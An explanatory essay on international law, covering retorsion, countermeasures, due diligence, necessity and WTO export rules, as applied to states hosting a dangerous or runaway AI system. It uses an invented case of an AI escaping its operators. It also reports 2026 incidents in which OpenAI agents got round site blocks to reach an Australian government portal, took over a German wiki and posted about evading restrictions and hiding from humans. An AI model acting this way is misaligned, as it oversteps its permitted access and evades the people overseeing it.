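# Economic Countermeasures and Retorsion Against States That Host Dangerous AI

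## What are retorsion and countermeasures, and how do they differ?

Retorsion and countermeasures are the two main kinds of peaceful pressure a state can put on another without a court order or a United Nations mandate. Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaks none of the acting state's international obligations. Cutting off voluntary aid is the standard example. A countermeasure breaks an obligation, such as a promise in a trade treaty, but international law excuses the breach because the target state acted unlawfully first and the measure aims to make it stop.

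Retorsion and countermeasures both matter for advanced AI because a dangerous system can run in one country (the host state) and do damage in others. Dias (2024) points out in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* that, outside the UN Security Council, each state has to enforce its own rights. A responding state, which takes economic or diplomatic measures against the host state, might withhold chips, raise tariffs, block investment or expel diplomats. Some of these measures are lawful without further justification, and others break treaties that the responding state has signed.

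The rules on this are mostly customary law, which consists of unwritten rules based on general practice that states accept as law. The usual written statement of them is the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), or ILC Articles, by the International Law Commission, a UN body of 34 legal experts. The Commission described the articles as partly codification and partly development of the law. They are not a treaty, but courts still rely on them. In 1997 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, relied on an earlier draft in the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case, a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube.

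### An invented case

Suppose a private company in State H runs a data centre with 100,000 AI chips. The company has lost control of an AI system there, and the system is disrupting networks in State A. H's government refuses to shut it down. A and H both belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). They have also signed a chip supply agreement and an investment treaty, which protects each state's investors in the other's territory. A sells H $4 billion of goods a year, including $2.5 billion of chips, and buys $6 billion of goods from H.

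A's government could recall its ambassador, end an aid programme, stop the chip shipments, put a tariff on the $6 billion of imports, or freeze the shares that H's companies hold in A. H will probably protest against all of these in much the same way, but A needs to sort them by legal status before it acts, because they are not all treated alike in law.

### Wrongful acts and injured states

Under Article 2 of the ILC Articles, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it under international law breaches one of its international obligations. A state's failure to act can also qualify. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, the ICJ held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, that there were mines in its waters and did not warn other states. According to the Commission, intent to harm and actual damage are not general requirements, though a particular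 obligation may require either.

The data centre in H is private, so what happens inside it is not automatically H's conduct. H's refusal to step in is H's own conduct, however, and it is wrongful if H owed A a duty to act. The ILC Articles don't settle whether host states have such a duty, because they cover the consequences of breaking international obligations rather than the content of those obligations. Under Article 3, only international law decides whether an act is internationally wrongful, so H can't excuse a breach by showing that its ministers have no statutory power to close a private data centre. Likewise, if a treaty forbids A's chip ban, A can't justify the ban by citing a domestic export-control law that authorises it.

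An injured state is, roughly, the state whose own rights the wrongful act has infringed. Article 42 covers a state to which the wrongdoer owed the obligation individually, as under a two-party treaty. Where the wrongdoer owed the obligation to a whole group of states, a member of that group normally counts as injured only if the breach specially affects it. The Commission's example is pollution of the high seas: every party to the law of the sea treaty has an interest in clean water, but the states whose beaches the toxic waste reaches are the injured ones. (There is also a narrow category for treaties such as disarmament pacts, where one party's breach upends everyone's position.)

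State A, whose networks are down, resembles the coastal state with the polluted beach, but State B, whose networks are running normally, does not. Whether B could still take countermeasures in the general interest is unsettled. The Commission called the practice embryonic in 2001, and Dias still found too little evidence for such a right in 2024, though support had grown since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

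### What retorsion allows

The Commission's commentary on the chapter headed *Countermeasures* describes retorsion as unfriendly conduct, whatever its motive, that is consistent with all of the acting state's international obligations. Its examples are limits on normal diplomatic relations, embargoes of various kinds and the withdrawal of voluntary aid. *State Responsibility for "Targeted Sanctions"* (Tzanakopoulos, 2019) adds the example of a state barring particular foreigners from its territory, which is lawful because states have no general duty to let foreigners in.

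Retorsion is lawful in itself, so A does not have to justify it, and H need not have done anything wrong. A could recall its ambassador on the first day because it suspects that the system is running in H. The law of countermeasures would not require A to warn H, keep its response proportionate or plan for reversal. If the suspicion turns out to be mistaken, A has acted in an unfriendly way but has not broken international law. B can do the same, whether or not it is an injured state.

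### What a countermeasure excuses

A countermeasure needs much more. Under Article 22, an act that would otherwise be wrongful is not wrongful "if and to the extent" that it qualifies as a countermeasure against the state responsible for an earlier wrong. Article 49 fixes the purpose: the injured state may act only to induce the wrongdoer to stop and to repair the harm. Punishment is not a permitted aim, and neither is the use of force. (There are also limits on the size of the measure, and the injured state normally has to call on the wrongdoer first.)

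A countermeasure excuses the breach of an obligation but does not end the obligation, which is why the International Law Commission describes defences of this kind as a shield rather than a sword. If A has promised H chips and withholds them as a countermeasure, A still owes H the chips. Its defence lasts only while the conditions for countermeasures hold, so once H has shut the system down and made good the damage, A must resume shipments. For the same reason, A should choose reversible measures as far as possible.

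A may respond to disrupted networks by suspending largely unrelated trade obligations. The Commission rejected a requirement that countermeasures match the breached obligation, partly because an injured state may have no equivalent obligation to suspend. But it added that a measure closely related to the original breach is more likely to count as necessary and proportionate. On that view, A could more easily justify suspending trade obligations on chips, which the runaway system runs on, than on fruit.

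The excuse also applies only against H. If A's ban cuts off chips that A has promised by treaty to State C, because companies in C resell them to H, then H's wrongdoing gives A no defence against C. But the Commission accepts that companies may lose business or even go bankrupt when a state suspends a trade agreement, and that they cannot complain unless they hold rights of their own.

A state that takes countermeasures also bears the risk of being wrong. In the Commission's phrase, it "acts at its peril". If A bans chip exports to H and it later emerges that the disruption came from a data centre somewhere else, the ban was a breach from the start, even if A acted in good faith. Once H shows that A broke an obligation, A has to show that it had an excuse. That could be very hard to do quickly when an AI system may have copied itself across several countries, which is a good reason for A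 to use up its options for retorsion first.

### Sanctions, and the suspension of treaties

The terminology in this area is inconsistent. Lawyers used to call countermeasures "reprisals", a word they now mostly use for armed conflict. Alcaide Fernández, in *Countermeasures* (2020), an annotated bibliography, notes that some writers count retorsion as a kind of countermeasure. Governments rarely label their measures as either. Dias cites the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a regulation that lets the EU respond to economic coercion, as a rare case of open reliance on countermeasures.

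"Sanctions" is the loosest term. In ordinary speech it covers anything from a travel ban to a full embargo, and a given sanction may be retorsion, a countermeasure or a plain breach of the law. Tzanakopoulos would reserve the word for collective action by an international organisation, above all the Security Council. The UN Charter uses only the term "measures". The Council's measures have a separate legal basis, because Article 25 of the Charter makes its decisions binding on all members and Article 103 puts Charter duties above those in other treaties. If the Council ordered every state to stop selling chips to H, A could comply even if its chip-supply agreement did not allow it. A would need a separate justification only for steps that went beyond the order. This route is closed if H or one of its friends is a permanent member of the Council and vetoes the order.

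Suspending a treaty because the other side has broken it is easy to confuse with a countermeasure, since in both cases a state stops doing what the treaty requires. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980) governs this kind of suspension. It applies only to a material breach, meaning that a party repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its object or purpose. If the treaty has two parties, the other party may then terminate or suspend it. If it has more, a single party can generally suspend it towards the defaulting state only if the breach specially affects that party.

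In the invented case the differences would matter a good deal:

- **Which breach counts.** Article 60 lets A suspend the treaty that H has broken. H's failure to stop the AI system probably breaks no term of the chip-supply agreement, unless A had the foresight to write a safety condition into it. A countermeasure can answer the breach of one obligation by withholding performance of an unrelated one, and the original breach need not be material.
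- **What happens to the obligation.** Suspension releases both sides from performing the treaty while it lasts, so H no longer has to perform either. A countermeasure leaves the treaty in force, and H remains bound by it.
- **Procedure.** Under Article 65 of the Convention, A must notify the other parties and normally wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If another party objects, they must look for a settlement, and after twelve months without one, either side can start a conciliation procedure.

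The two can overlap. Article 73 of the Convention leaves questions of state responsibility open, so if H did break a safety condition in the chip agreement, A could suspend the agreement and still claim reparation for the harm.

### The same embargo under two labels

Whether an embargo is lawful depends on what the state imposing it has promised. If A stops all chip sales to State N, which is outside the WTO and has no treaty with A, the embargo is retorsion. The same order against H would conflict with A's WTO commitments and the chip-supply agreement, so A would need a justification.

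In the *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), Nicaragua argued before the International Court of Justice that American economic pressure was an unlawful intervention in its affairs. In passages that Tzanakopoulos quotes, the Court held that measures such as cutting sugar quotas or ending aid did not breach the customary rule against intervention, and that a state may stop trading with another when it likes unless a treaty or some other specific obligation prevents it. But it also held, by twelve votes to three, that the United States had broken its 1956 friendship treaty with Nicaragua by attacking Nicaraguan territory and by declaring a general trade embargo on 1 May 1985.

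Tzanakopoulos makes a similar point about the sanctions the United States reimposed on Iran in 2018. He argues that without the two countries' 1955 Treaty of Amity, those sanctions would probably not have breached any obligation the United States owed Iran.

A measure's classification can also change over time. If the chip-supply agreement lets either side withdraw and A does so under its terms, a ban that would have breached it in January might be retorsion by December, at least as far as that agreement is concerned. Treaties without an exit clause are harder to leave. Article 56 of the Vienna Convention permits withdrawal from them only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it requires at least twelve months' notice.

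### Three questions, in order

For any measure that A is considering, the legal analysis runs as follows.

1. Does the measure break an obligation that A owes H? If it doesn't, it is retorsion and there is nothing more to ask.
2. If it does, does an exception in the treaty cover it? The best known is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on trade in goods, which lets members depart from trade rules for essential security interests. If an exception applies, A has kept within the treaty.
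3. If no exception applies, is the measure a valid countermeasure? If it fails here too, A has committed an internationally wrongful act of its own. H is now an injured state, and may have countermeasures of its own to take.

The security exception comes before the countermeasure because a countermeasure excuses a breach, and if the exception applies there is no breach to excuse. This order follows the International Law Commission's distinction between the elements of an obligation and the circumstances that excuse breaking it. A also has practical reasons to prefer it. The exception depends on A's own security interests, whereas a countermeasure requires A to prove that H wronged it. A countermeasure may also be unavailable. Article 55 of the ILC Articles lets states replace the general rules with special ones, and lawyers dispute whether the WTO's system for authorising retaliation does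 this.

A has to ask these questions separately for each obligation that a measure affects, because an exception in one treaty does not excuse the breach of another. A chip ban that GATT Article XXI permits could still breach the chip-supply agreement, and freezing the shares of H's companies would need its own analysis under the investment treaty.

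## What must a host state have done wrong before others may suspend treaty obligations?

No general rule of international law forbids a state to host a dangerous AI system. Even if State A can prove that a system in State H's data centre is disrupting A's networks and that H's government refuses to act, A can't suspend a treaty as a countermeasure until it identifies an obligation that H owed it and broke.

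A host state could plausibly have breached any of three obligations. The first is due diligence, the duty to take reasonable steps to stop serious harm to other states coming from its territory. The second is the duty to respect other states' sovereignty. The third is any specific promise about AI that the host state has made by treaty. Governments disagree about whether due diligence and sovereignty are binding rules in cyberspace, and treaties with firm duties on dangerous AI barely exist yet.

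### The laboratory and the state

A state answers only for its own conduct, so A must first establish what H itself did. The ILC Articles treat as the state's conduct the acts of its ministries, armies and other organs, of private people it instructs, directs or controls, and of companies that exercise governmental powers under domestic law. An ordinary AI laboratory fits none of these descriptions, even if the government buys its products or owns some of its shares.

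The threshold for control is high. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but it declined to treat their abuses as American conduct because it saw no proof that Washington had effective control of the operations in question. According to *Cyber Operations, Artificial Intelligence and the Law of State Responsibility*, a note by the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva, AI may make such control harder to prove, so a state could finance or benefit from a harmful AI operation and still avoid responsibility.

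When an AI agent has escaped its operators' control, there may be no human decision that the state could have directed. The non-profit Partnership on AI accepts in Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* that the actions of AI agents are not directly attributable to a state.

H could still make the laboratory's conduct its own by endorsing it. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the ICJ held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy, but not for the initial seizure. The Court held that the occupation became an act of the Iranian state once Ayatollah Khomeini had approved it and the Iranian authorities had decided to prolong it. If H's president announced that the runaway system was serving the nation and should keep running, A could make the same argument. A bare refusal to intervene probably wouldn't make the laboratory's conduct H's own, but it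 is an omission by H, and a state can breach its due diligence obligation by omission.

### Due diligence

The leading case is still Corfu Channel, in which mines killed more than forty British sailors. The ICJ held Albania responsible without establishing who had laid them, because a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states.

Most of the argument was about what Albania knew. The Court refused to presume that a state knows everything that happens on its territory, but it accepted indirect evidence. It inferred knowledge partly from Albania's close watch on the strait. H would struggle to deny knowledge, since A has asked it to shut the system down. In a less obvious case, A could send H a diplomatic note with its technical evidence, after which H could not plead ignorance.

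H must also have been able to act. In its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, the ICJ described the duty to prevent genocide as one of conduct rather than result, so a state that made a serious effort and failed has complied. Due diligence works the same way. While the system stays in a data centre, H can clearly act, by sending in the police or cutting the power. If the system had copied itself onto thousands of rented servers, H might have a defence.

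The main authority on what steps are reasonable is the 2010 Pulp Mills case, in which Argentina complained about pulp mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river between them. The ICJ held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant damage to another state's environment. The state must adopt suitable rules and enforce them with some vigilance, including against private operators.

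Argentina won only part of its case. The Court found no proof of unlawful pollution, but it found that Uruguay had failed to notify Argentina properly before authorising the mills. It considered a declaration of that breach a sufficient remedy, and the mill already running stayed open.

H can't decide for itself how much care is enough. According to a commentary from Columbia Law School, the ICJ and the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea have treated due diligence in environmental matters as an objective standard rather than one left largely to a state's discretion. Relevant factors include scientific and technological information, international rules and standards, and the risk of harm.

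There is no settled equivalent for AI, but a research abstract, *From Compute to Coercion*, outlines one. Under its framework, a state would regulate cloud and computing providers more strictly when harm is more likely or more serious, when the danger is known, and when the provider has more control over the infrastructure and more practical ways to act. The state might require providers to identify their customers, keep records, report defined kinds of high-risk activity and, in some cases, suspend access. The duty would remain the state's, and the abstract expressly does not claim that private providers bear a general due diligence obligation under international law.

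A has a good factual case under these tests because H knows about the system, could stop it, and has done nothing. A's legal case is weaker, for three reasons.

Pulp Mills concerned a river, and the International Law Commission's separate 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm cover only harm caused through physical consequences. That would include an AI system wrecking a power station, but perhaps not copying a database. Instead, a state harmed by an AI system could rely on Corfu Channel, which has no such limit, but it would have to show that the system's acts violated its rights.

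Timing is a more serious difficulty when the concern is future AI systems. Under Article 14 of the ILC Articles, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event occurs. If H hosts a system that experts consider catastrophically dangerous but that has not yet hurt anyone, H has not breached such a duty, and A cannot suspend treaty obligations on that ground. In Pulp Mills, the ICJ recognised a procedural duty to carry out an environmental impact assessment where a planned industrial activity risks significant cross-border harm. If states accepted a similar duty to assess and notify for frontier AI, H could breach it before any damage occurred, but no international court has extended the duty that far.

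Governments also disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Finland and Japan have published legal positions that treat it as an obligation. The United States told the UN in 2021 that it had not identified the state practice and sense of legal duty needed to support a general obligation. Britain, Israel and New Zealand have expressed similar doubts about a rule specific to cyberspace. Australia says only that a state that knows of a wrongful act coming from its territory, and can end it, "should" take reasonable steps to do so.

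UN members' list of voluntary norms for state behaviour online says that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful acts. Sceptics reasonably argue that UN members would hardly have needed to list this as a voluntary norm if they thought it was already law. The reply is that Corfu Channel established a general principle, which does not have to be proved again for each new technology. The Partnership on AI's article claims only that international law "arguably" imposes a duty of care on states that allow others to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory.

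The reply seems the better argument in a case as stark as H's, where a government knowingly lets serious damage continue, but it is a much weaker basis for requiring states to supervise every laboratory in advance. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study of cyber law by experts convened by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, accepted a duty to stop known harmful operations but not a general duty to prevent them. A state's past statements also matter. If A were Britain, H would cite Britain's own doubts against it.

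### Sovereignty

The duty to respect sovereignty is less useful to A than due diligence, though it sounds broader. It applies between states, so a private laboratory does not breach it by hacking a foreign ministry. A could invoke it directly only if H itself ran the system, for example through its army or intelligence service.

In that situation A would have to show a violation of sovereignty. In *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Tsvetelina van Benthem sets out the two grounds in the *Tallinn Manual*. A state violates another's sovereignty if it infringes the other's territorial integrity, or if it interferes with or usurps the other's inherently governmental functions. Van Benthem then raises a question that AI makes acute. If a state uses an AI model to defend itself, and the model mounts an operation that interferes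 with another state's sovereignty, has the deploying state broken the rule even though nobody intended or knew of the operation?

Under the ILC Articles, what a state must have done wrong depends on the particular obligation. Scholars have examined this question most fully for the related ban on the use of force. Buchan (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, includes the examples of a drone led to the wrong person by faulty facial recognition and a border-patrol drone that kills somebody in a third state. Buchan explains that lawyers have rarely had to ask whether breaching the ban requires intention or causation, since both are usually present when a state fires a conventional weapon.

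Marques, a doctoral researcher at Leeds Law School, argued in 2026 that international law is moving towards objective tests of an operation's effects, their causes, and whether they were reasonably foreseeable. A state that deploys an AI cyber tool without adequate testing or supervision would then be responsible for harm that follows from the tool's predictable behaviour. He adds that under Article 7 of the ILC Articles, a state remains responsible when its organs exceed their instructions. An AI system is not an organ, so Article 7 applies only by analogy. Still, it would be odd if a state were responsible for an officer who exceeded his orders and not for an AI system that exceeded its instructions. The hard cases will be those in which the state tested the system properly but it still did something nobody foresaw.

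States disagree about sovereignty for fairly practical reasons. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes a trade-off in which a binding rule protects a state against foreign intrusion, while rejecting or limiting the rule leaves the state freer to run its own operations abroad. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and China treat sovereignty as a rule that applies to cyber operations, but Britain does not. Its Attorney General, Jeremy Wright, argued in 2018 that current law contains no specific ban on cyber activity beyond the rule against intervention. The American position is less clear. The Pentagon's general counsel said in 2020 that state practice did not support a general ban on cyber operations in another state's territory without its consent, but in 2021 the United States accepted that some operations of this kind could violate international law.

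The dispute also affects due diligence. If a private system in H intrudes on A's networks, A has to explain which of its rights the intrusion would have violated had H carried it out. If A recognises sovereignty as a rule, it can simply cite its sovereignty. Otherwise it must show something worse, such as coercive interference in its affairs or damage comparable to an armed attack.

### Promises about AI, and states that never made them

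A specific treaty would spare A most of these arguments. If H had promised to shut down any system that escaped its operators' control, within 24 hours of a request, A would only need to show that the request was sent and the system was still running 24 hours later.

Very little binding international law deals specifically with dangerous AI. The UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics, the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct are not binding. The Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention on AI is a treaty, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its general terms contain no duty to switch off a dangerous system. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies, and non-member states never agreed to it. Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup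 Call* that the industry's own warnings call for urgent international efforts to regulate AI.

A treaty limiting the training of very powerful AI systems would bind only the states that join it. Suppose that A, B and C conclude such a treaty and H stays out. Under Articles 34 and 35 of the Vienna Convention, the treaty creates no obligation for H unless H expressly accepts it in writing. Even if A is right that H is reckless, H commits no wrongful act merely by exceeding the limit. A therefore cannot justify breaking a trade treaty with H as a countermeasure for non-compliance.

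A, B and C also cannot solve the problem by agreeing among themselves to cut off non-members. If their treaty requires A to stop selling chips to H, A has a duty to B and C to impose the ban, but it still owes H any trade duties it had before, because Article 30 of the Vienna Convention keeps the older treaty in force between A and H. A would have to justify the ban under that older treaty or another rule of law.

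H may have relevant obligations even if it has not joined the AI agreement. If H has signed but not ratified it, H must not defeat the agreement's object and purpose, at least until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A treaty rule can also become custom, which would bind H unless it had objected persistently while the rule was forming. H also owes due diligence whether or not it joins. If H's system harms A, A can rely on that duty to the extent that it applies between them, but A cannot invoke the treaty's limit as if H had accepted it.

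### Two incidents in 2026

In two real incidents, agents developed by the American company OpenAI reached systems abroad without permission, but the facts fell far short of those in the invented case.

On 18 June 2026, agents that OpenAI had set to research public health spending got into non-public parts of an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agents had tried other routes after the site repeatedly blocked them, but did not appear to have reached anyone's personal medical data, according to Common Dreams' *Australian Officials Investigating OpenAI's Hacking of Country's Universal Healthcare System Portal* (2026). OpenAI detected this on 11 August and notified Australia on 10 September by email to a generic address, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA*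 (2026).

The German case came earlier, in May and June. Agents took over a 25-year-old programming wiki and posted more than 18,000 messages, some about getting around restrictions and hiding from humans, according to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua's *Агенти OpenAI захопили німецький вікіфорум і тижнями приховували цей інцидент* (2026), which draws on Euronews. OpenAI officials knew for weeks without making it public, according to ETV Bharat's *Rogue OpenAI Agents Turn German Website Into Message Board For Other Bots* (2026), which relays a Reuters investigation.

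OpenAI's July intrusion into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI tools, does not appear to be a breach by the United States. OpenAI is a private company, and the press accounts contain no sign that any American official directed the agents. The US government did not adopt their actions either. *Why We Must Tackle AI through Laws, not Bureaucratic Regulations*, on the blog Thinkable Review, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent holds developers liable for their AI systems and would not accept "a bunch of agents" as OpenAI's excuse. He put the responsibility on the company, whereas Iran endorsed the embassy seizure.

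That leaves due diligence, and on the public record that claim fails for lack of evidence that the US government knew about the intrusions. The accounts trace what OpenAI knew and when, but none mentions an American agency that knew about either intrusion while it was happening. OpenAI itself noticed the Medicare access only after almost eight weeks, when there was nothing for Washington to stop. The Hugging Face attack, which might have alerted Washington to the general danger, became public only in late July.

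Australia could argue instead that the United States, which had jurisdiction over the company, should have had rules in place beforehand. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, said prevention could be as simple as disconnecting the computer from the internet. The United States could also have required companies to report such incidents promptly. OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament in October that reporting them was at their own discretion, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

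But states give the least support to this preventive version of due diligence, and the state it would bind here denies that a general due diligence obligation exists. The harm was also small. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the intrusion "relatively minor".

Germany is in a better legal position because it accepts due diligence and sovereignty as binding, but the facts of its case are weaker. The agents hijacked a privately run hobbyists' site, which is hard to describe as serious harm to the German state or interference with its governmental functions.

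No government appears to have publicly accused the United States of breaking international law over either incident. Albanese expressed Australia's "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In November his government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review, and now plans mandatory incident reporting and a new regulator with power to penalise companies. The review's findings remain unpublished, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), so outsiders can't tell whether its members considered American responsibility. The European Commission received a report from OpenAI and opened an inquiry, according to LB.ua.

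Even a domestic case against the company looks difficult. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer, told Information Age that an AI agent cannot hold intent or knowledge, so a prosecutor would have to prove the intent or knowledge of the person or company that deployed it. Australia's federal police had not opened an investigation by November because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

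The Medicare case would be much stronger if agents returned to the portal and disabled it, Australia sent the United States the evidence and asked it to intervene, and the United States did nothing for a month. US knowledge and capacity to act would then be clear, and the harm would be harder to dismiss. The United States would still contest the rule itself, but Australia could at least point to a failure to act. A government that finds a foreign AI agent in its systems should therefore notify the host state as well as the company, even if it has no plans to retaliate.

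### Options without a breach

A state that can't show a breach by the host state can't take countermeasures, but it can still use retorsion or rely on any exception in the treaty it wants to depart from, such as the GATT security exception.

A's remaining option is to plead necessity, which Article 25 of the ILC Articles deliberately restricts. Unlike a countermeasure, necessity can excuse a breach towards a state that has done nothing wrong. A would have to show that breaking its obligation was the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of H, of any other state to which A owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. The plea also fails if the obligation excludes it or if A contributed to the emergency.

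The ICJ applied the conditions for a plea of necessity strictly in the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case. Hungary had stopped work on the dams, citing dangers to its water supply and environment. The Court accepted that both were essential interests but rejected the plea because the dangers were uncertain, Hungary had other ways to deal with them, and Hungary had helped bring the situation about. The Court also said that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is already certain and inevitable. Warnings about future AI systems would rarely meet that standard, because experts disagree so widely.

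In the invented case the peril is present, so A meets one condition that Hungary did not. The "only way" condition is harder to meet, because H's data centre already has its 100,000 chips and the system will keep running on them whether or not another shipment arrives. Stopping deliveries to put pressure on H would protect A's networks only if H gave in. A has a better argument if the system is spreading onto each new batch of chips as H installs it, because every shipment adds directly to the danger.

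H would also argue that A contributed to the emergency by selling it the chips. Under the International Law Commission's commentary, a state is disqualified only if its contribution was substantial rather than incidental, so ordinary sales made before anyone knew of the problem should not count. Shipments that A allowed after its own experts had warned it would be much harder to defend. Even if A's plea succeeds, it may have to compensate H for the loss, a question Article 27 leaves open.

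## When is an export ban merely unfriendly, and when does it break a treaty?

Between members of the World Trade Organization, an export ban normally breaks the GATT unless one of the treaty's exceptions covers it. Many people assume export controls are unfriendly but lawful, because governments have restricted sales of sensitive goods for centuries and the International Law Commission's examples of retorsion include embargoes.

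An export ban is merely unfriendly where no treaty applies. The European External Action Service's *Third Party Countermeasures under International Law* (2022), a staff note written for EU governments after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, accepts that the EU had no general duty to trade with Russia. Voetelink (2022), in *International Export Control Law*, traces export control to sovereignty. A state may own weapons to defend itself, so it may also make and sell them, and it has good reason to check which ones leave its territory.

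But according to the EU staff note, the EU's embargoes on imports from and exports to Russia breached the GATT on their face and were lawful only because the GATT's security exception covered them. State A's chip ban also breaches the GATT on its face, so it is retorsion only if a GATT exception covers it and the chip-supply agreement with State H allows it.

### Articles XI and I

Article XI:1 of the GATT forbids "prohibitions or restrictions other than duties, taxes or other charges" on trade in goods between members, whether imposed through quotas, import or export licences "or other measures". To find a breach, a panel (the trade experts who hear a WTO dispute) must identify a government measure that prohibits or restricts trade, and panels have read both requirements broadly.

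In the leading case, from the 1980s, Japan's trade ministry pressed Japanese companies not to export semiconductors below cost to markets other than the United States. Japan argued that its requests had no legal force. The WTO's *Article XI General Elimination of Quantitative Restrictions*, which collects the case law, reports that the 1988 panel applied Article XI because companies had sufficient incentives or disincentives to comply and the scheme depended essentially on government action. The ministry had made repeated direct requests, required exporters to report their prices and monitored costs company by company. The panel accepted that looser consultation between governments and industry could fall outside Article XI. Still, A could not escape the rule by privately pressing its chipmakers to drop their customers in H.

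H would not have to show that it had lost any shipments. A 1990 panel noted that an import quota counts as a restriction whether or not it has impeded imports. One reason, according to a 1984 panel, is that quotas create uncertainty that can affect investment plans.

Article XI has a few exceptions of its own, but none concerns danger abroad. For example, a member may temporarily restrict exports to relieve a critical shortage of food or other essential products at home, so A could limit chip exports if its own hospitals were running out of chips.

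Under Article I:1, the most-favoured-nation rule, any "advantage, favour, privilege or immunity" that a member grants to goods destined for any other country must extend "immediately and unconditionally" to like goods destined for every WTO member. The rule covers export charges and export formalities, including licensing. If buyers in State C can order A's chips freely while buyers in H need a licence, C's buyers have an advantage that H's buyers lack. H could also point to easier terms for State N, which is outside the WTO, because the comparison is with any other country.

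Article XI does not cover taxes, so A could lawfully put a heavy tax on chip exports, unless it has promised not to, as China did for most goods when it joined the WTO. But Article I does cover taxes, so A would have to tax chip exports to all members at the same rate, and its allies would pay as much as H.

### Licences, and the missing precedent

Most export controls are licence requirements rather than flat bans. In 1999 a panel ruling on India's import restrictions held that a licence officials can refuse is itself a restriction, because some goods may never get through. The panel relied partly on the semiconductor case, in which an earlier panel had counted delays of up to three months in issuing Japanese export licences as a restriction. In a later case about Chinese raw materials, the panel reasoned that a licence may accompany a measure that an exception already permits, provided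 the licence adds no further restriction. China's licences failed this test because officials could demand an undefined number of "other" documents. The WTO's Appellate Body later set aside the panel's findings on China's licences on procedural grounds, so they serve only as a guide.

No panel has yet applied Article I or Article XI of the GATT to export controls imposed for security reasons. China brought a complaint against American chip controls in December 2022, but it has not reached a panel. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, considers whether those controls breach the two articles and calls it a "close call".

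The closest precedent on Article I of the GATT is from 1949, when Czechoslovakia objected that the United States required licences for exports to some destinations and not others. The United States replied that Article I did not require uniform formalities for security restrictions. The members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1 under the treaty's exceptions, without deciding what Article I required. South Korea made a similar complaint in 2019, after Japan stopped allowing bulk licences for three products sold to Korea, and withdrew it in 2023 before any ruling.

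The best American argument on Article XI is that its drafters were thinking of quotas, and that "export licences" means licences that share out a quota. Jaffe finds some support for this in the dispute over China's export limits on rare earths. The United States, the EU and Japan challenged China's rules on which companies could export, but did not rely on Article XI for that part of their case. They also left out Article I, which he takes as a sign that states consider it of little use against export controls. That inference seems weak, because China's quotas applied to foreign buyers generally and did not favour any of them.

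There is stronger evidence that a security-based export ban breaches Article XI unless the security exception in Article XXI justifies it. The exceptions in Article XI don't mention security. A 2012 WTO decision requires members to notify all their quantitative restrictions and justify each one, and WTO guidance lists Article XXI as a possible justification, which would be unnecessary if security restrictions broke no rule. Japan's trade ministry, METI, whose predecessor ran the 1980s chip scheme, also reads Article XI:1 as prohibiting quantitative export restrictions against WTO members.

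The American argument about licences also doesn't help a government that bans sales outright, because Article XI expressly covers prohibitions. When officials refuse nearly every licence application, the system is hard to tell apart from a ban, and China alleges that the United States treats the Chinese companies on its restricted list this way. A should therefore assume that a ban aimed at H breaches both articles and needs an exception.

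### Ten measures compared

The table covers the measures a responding state is most likely to consider.

| Measure | Obligation it may breach | When it stays retorsion |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export ban | GATT Article XI:1; Article I:1 if other countries still get chips; any supply agreement | No trade treaty or supply promise protects the target, or an exception applies under each one |
| Licence requirement | The same, if officials can refuse or delay | Licences are automatic and every destination faces the same rules |
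| Higher tariff | GATT Article II, if the rate exceeds the ceiling the state has promised; Article I:1 if only one member pays it | The rate stays below the ceiling and applies to all members |
| Import ban | GATT Articles XI:1 and I:1 | As for an export ban |
| Cut-off of cloud computing | Commitments under the services treaty, GATS; any digital trade agreement | Usually, if the order only stops the state's own companies selling abroad |
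| Investment screening | Investment treaties that promise entry to new investors; GATS commitments on foreign-owned service companies | The state has promised only to protect existing investments |
| Visa bans | Free-movement or visa-waiver agreements; GATS commitments on visiting staff; duties towards UN delegates | No such promise covers the traveller |
| Withdrawal of aid | A binding aid agreement | The aid is voluntary |
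| Ending research cooperation | A science or technology agreement | The cooperation is informal, or the state leaves on the agreement's own terms |
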